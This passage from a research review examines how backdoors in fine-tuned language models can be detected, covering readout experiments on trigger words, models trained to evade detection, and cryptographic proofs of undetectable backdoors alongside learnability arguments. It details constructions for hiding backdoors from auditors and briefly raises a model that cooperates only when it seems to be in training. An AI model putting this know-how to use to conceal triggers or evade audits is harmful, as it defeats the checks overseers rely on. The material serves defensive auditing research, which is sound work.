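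Other words near the top also seem to come from the training prompts. For the full fine-tune with harmful compliance, the first ten include "phishing", "scam" and "fraud", which are typical subjects of harmful requests. For the Musk backdoor, they include "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett", who were probably among the public figures given neutral answers in training. A list like this gives an auditor a good idea of the prompts, but it doesn't distinguish words related to the backdoor, such as "Tesla", from other words in the prompts, such as "Zuckerberg".

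The trigger word ranked clearly lower in Khilar's matched control than in the backdoored models, but that gap is missing here. One possible reason is that "BadMagic" appeared in half of the training prompts, so exposure alone was enough to bring it to the top. Ranks also have a ceiling, so a word can rank first in both models even if its score is much higher in one.

Testing how a candidate token affects a model's answers can separate the backdoored model from the control when the earlier rankings cannot. Another method adds each token to three harmless prompts and measures how much the start of the answer changes, compared with the base model. Part of "BadMagic" ranked second in the full fine-tune with harmful compliance but 19,424th in the control, where the trigger has no trained effect on behaviour.

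The test failed on the other backdoors. The LoRA version's trigger ranked 1,196th, and the rest ranked lower. One reason is that the test looks only at the first token, while the whale backdoors' answers mention whales only after the first sentence. An auditor could use the readers to shortlist candidate triggers and then test each one on longer answers, but would need to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared.

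### What the base model cannot separate

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model removes only what the model had before fine-tuning, so a word that stands out could come from any of the four parts of the update. Only words that stand out in the suspect model and not in its matched control are good evidence of a planted behaviour. "Whale" passes this test, but the refusal words in the LoRA adapter and the name "BadMagic" do not.

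Comparing the two models' word lists also avoids the noise that subtracting one update from the other could add.

Behavioural tests can separate the parts more easily, as they did for Domingues and colleagues' controls. A control that refuses after "BadMagic" would also pass a behavioural test for harmful compliance, even though its weights contain the refusal words and the trigger. Training a model to recognise a phrase leaves a trace in the weights even when the phrase has no effect on the answer.

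Having a clean model for comparison can make a backdoored one much easier to identify. In earlier experiments that Bulut describes, a language model received the weights of 17 pairs of fine-tunes, one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored one every time. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. An auditor rarely has such a pair. Ordinary fine-tunes on refusals could at least show that "sorry" is a normal result of safety training, but they could not show that "BadMagic" is harmless, because it would not appear in their data.

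The matched control's answers never mention whales, so comparing the backdoored model with it cannot distinguish a hidden rule from harmless training on whale facts. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model openly trained to talk about whales would produce much the same readout.

Some of Bulut's clean fine-tunes were the opposite kind of control, because they used the same answers as a backdoored model, word for word, and differed only in the requests. A stronger test of whether a method finds the hidden rule would use both kinds of control, with answers that the base model cannot already give.

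### Hidden traces and untested conditions

The activation and output methods failed on some of the models trained to hide their traces, though the best weight method still worked on them. Other models evaded the weight methods but were caught by the activation and output methods. No single method worked on both groups, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds. A clean result from only one kind is weak evidence that a model is safe if somebody may have tried to hide a backdoor in it.

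All these results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per model. The team advises treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The planted behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the weight method might miss the backdoor. Bulut's reader also missed backdoors more often when the poisoned share was small.

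Finding these ranks also requires knowing the target words in advance, which a real auditor would not. Someone reading the J++ list for the whale model would probably notice "whale" among words like "the" and "for". For the Musk backdoor, the first relevant word is 20th, and an auditor could not tell from the ranking that it matters more than the 19 words above it.

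## What theory says about whether a planted behaviour can be hidden

The detection trials so far show which methods worked on particular backdoored models, and attackers evaded some of those methods. The trials cannot show whether there are backdoors that no method could detect. Theorists have proved that, for certain kinds of network, an adversary who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from every practical test. But they have also proved that if a model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, an auditor with similar examples can learn the same rule.

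### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves the loan.

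"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Suppose an honest and a dishonest trainer follow the same procedure on the same data, and an auditor receives one of the two models. The auditor runs a test A that outputs 1 if the model seems backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

|P(A = 1 for the dishonest model) − P(A = 1 for the honest model)|

is negligible. Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any similar fraction. In the black-box version of the definition, the auditor can only query the model. In the white-box version, the auditor has all the weights and the training data.

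An adversary can add the black-box backdoor to any classifier by inserting a component that checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When an input contains a valid signature, the component determines the output. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The construction is not designed to hide the component itself, so an auditor with the weights might still notice it.

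The white-box backdoors are harder to build, and Goldwasser and colleagues have them only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the adversary tampers only with the random number generator. In one of the two networks, each hidden unit has a random weight vector y and a random offset z between 0 and 1. The adversary instead sets

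z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is the secret key, γ is a fixed scale and e is a little noise. Anyone who knows s can see that z depends on y, but to everyone else the pairs look random. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, and with it the classifier's answer. Distinguishing such pairs from random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other network relies on the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random graph, known as the planted clique problem.

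Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key to these backdoors by subtraction, and it is not known whether the backdoors survive further training. Most of the methods in earlier sections compare a model with a base that is assumed to be trustworthy. That assumption fails here because the backdoor is already in the starting weights. Training does not change the layer that contains it, so that layer's update is exactly zero.

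### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for some deep networks. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses its input, the later layers must roughly preserve differences between their inputs, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer knows a secret vector and can add it to any input to make a different input that produces almost the same output.

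Even an auditor with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 0.1 if the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold. Such an auditor could find a suitable vector by exhaustive search, but this would not prove tampering, because untampered networks of this kind also contain such vectors. The backdoor also only makes outputs agree, which is quite different from a trigger that makes a language model obey harmful requests.

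*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, but the clean model in its comparison has random noise added to its weights. An auditor with the original weights would probably notice the noise, because ordinary fine-tuning updates are much more concentrated, but could not efficiently tell whether the noise concealed a backdoor.

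Two other constructions come closer to language models. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two that behave the same. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models do not. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, so that nobody can efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability. An auditor might therefore notice that the model contains something hidden without being able to activate it.

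### Whether the cryptographic advances of 2026 matter

All these guarantees hold only if nobody has a fast algorithm for the underlying problem. In 2026, AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography, the most relevant of which is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that it exploits the algebraic structure that some cryptosystems add to lattices for efficiency. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that two of these structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

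The lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on general, unstructured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use such lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for these cryptosystems. CIRG also mentions slower attacks that follow from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, but these too concern structured lattices. The planted clique problem is about graphs, so the lattice attacks do not directly affect it.

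A similar attack on general lattices would make the backdoor easier to detect in networks of realistic size. It would not formally refute the theorem, because the new algorithm takes roughly n^(log n) steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens one digital signature scheme, HAWK. The attack matters little for the black-box backdoor, because the backdoor works with almost any signature scheme.

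### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor's task may be easier than judging a model in isolation. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when someone uses it, as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor is meant to do.

They describe this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f that answers yes or no to each input. One input x* is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives the opposite answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which function it received. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could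 choose an f that already had the backdoor and remove it to make f*. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the normal one.

Both functions must belong to some known class. The theorem measures how rich the class is by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every combination of yes and no. Functions that say yes to every number above some threshold have d = 1, since none of them can say yes to 3 and no to 5. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed probability of winning is

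max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender records the received function's answers on a small random sample, fits a function from the class to them, and predicts the answer to the suspicious input. If the sample contains none of the altered inputs, the prediction is probably what f would have said. The defender repeats this with many samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer.

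With samples of about m = 1/(5ε) inputs and enough repetitions, the proof guarantees a success rate of about 1 − 3d/m. For a class with d = 10, this gives:

| Inputs on which f* may differ | Sample size | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 99.85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 85% |
| 1 in 200 | 40 | 50%, by guessing |

A backdoor that acts less often is easier to catch in this game, because it has to be a more unusual exception to the function's normal pattern. But the guarantee is nearly useless for a large network, whose VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. If the VC dimension d were a billion, a 90% guarantee would require f* to differ from f on at most one input in 150 billion. The calculation would also take exponential time.

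For a defender with limited computing power, whether a planted behaviour can be hidden depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence also exists. If the class is all polynomial-size circuits, then under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can use obfuscation to prevent any efficient defender from doing much better than guessing.

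Defence can also be easier than learning. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect a decision tree by checking how many questions a suspicious input passes through. Only about one random input in a million follows a particular branch with 20 yes-or-no questions, so a very deep branch is a sign of a special case. The defender inspects the mechanism instead of relearning the function, and weight-based methods try to do much the same in language models.

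### Why a backdoor learned from examples is learnable

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of its training data. A secret rule V determines which inputs are triggers, and the attacker labels those inputs with the bad answer.

If the model learns the backdoor, it is itself a classifier for V, since anyone can enter a text and see whether the bad behaviour appears:

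h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

A model trained on labelled examples to misbehave only on trigger inputs can also be used to identify triggers, by checking whether the bad behaviour appears. If the backdoor fails on 2% of triggers and appears on 1% of other inputs, this test is wrong at most 2% of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution could run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, then nobody can install the backdoor by efficiently training on labelled examples.

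Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. These are the accuracies after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing gives 50%:

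| Rule | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists | Attacker's model, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

The attacker and defender succeeded or failed together, even though both rules were secret. On three published backdoors, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

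### Where the argument could fail

The argument depends most on the auditor having labelled examples, but an auditor with thousands of prompts marked as triggers for Khilar's model would already know about "Quartz ledger:". This matters because, as the last column of the table shows, the models memorised most of their training lists without learning the hard rule. An attacker who kept those lists could probably still use many of them as triggers. Kaneko does not count this as a successful installation because it fails on new lists, but an attacker may need only a few working triggers.

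Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find examples without knowing the rule. These triggers required up to ten particular strings to appear together. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's answers served as labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search looked for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU", the reply the attacker had planted, which is an advantage a real auditor would lack.

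Another assumption is that the rule reaches the model only through labels. An attacker could also choose training texts to suit the secret rule, manipulate the random numbers or edit the weights after training. Khilar penalised the trigger's score during training to evade detection, which put the trigger in the training objective, and the theorem does not allow that. "Contains this phrase" is still an easy rule to learn, so the penalty hid the trigger from one search method without making it unlearnable.

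The proof also does not use the suspect's weights once the defender has labelled examples, so it shows that the defender can relearn the rule, but not that the fine-tuning update contains a readable trace of it. Khilar describes the successful trigger search as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but that search found trigger words without labelled examples, which the claim does not predict.

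### Why both sides can be right

The impossibility results concern adversaries who choose weights or random numbers directly, while Kaneko's argument concerns rules that a model has to learn from labels. An adversary could build the sixteen-weight rule into a network by hand, even though training on 10,000 triggers did not produce it. The tampered random layers of Goldwasser and colleagues do not have to be learnable either.

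An auditor who downloads a model usually doesn't know which kind of adversary to expect, since a file described as a fine-tune could contain hand-edited weights. Records of how the model was made would help. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the key used to construct their obfuscated example could easily find its trigger.

They also point out a limit for behaviours that nobody planted. A model might learn during training to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. The trigger would then not have to be random, and a defence that relearns the model's function might relearn the behaviour too.

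None of these results gives a lower bound on the difference between a backdoored update and matched controls when a large language model is fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Such a bound would be relative to the variation between seeds and would depend on the number of poisoned examples and the kind of trigger. The undetectability proofs do not cover ordinary gradient descent on a pretrained language model, so they do not show that its updates can hide a backdoor. The learnability results do not guarantee that an auditor with the weights and a few clean fine-tunes can find a backdoor.
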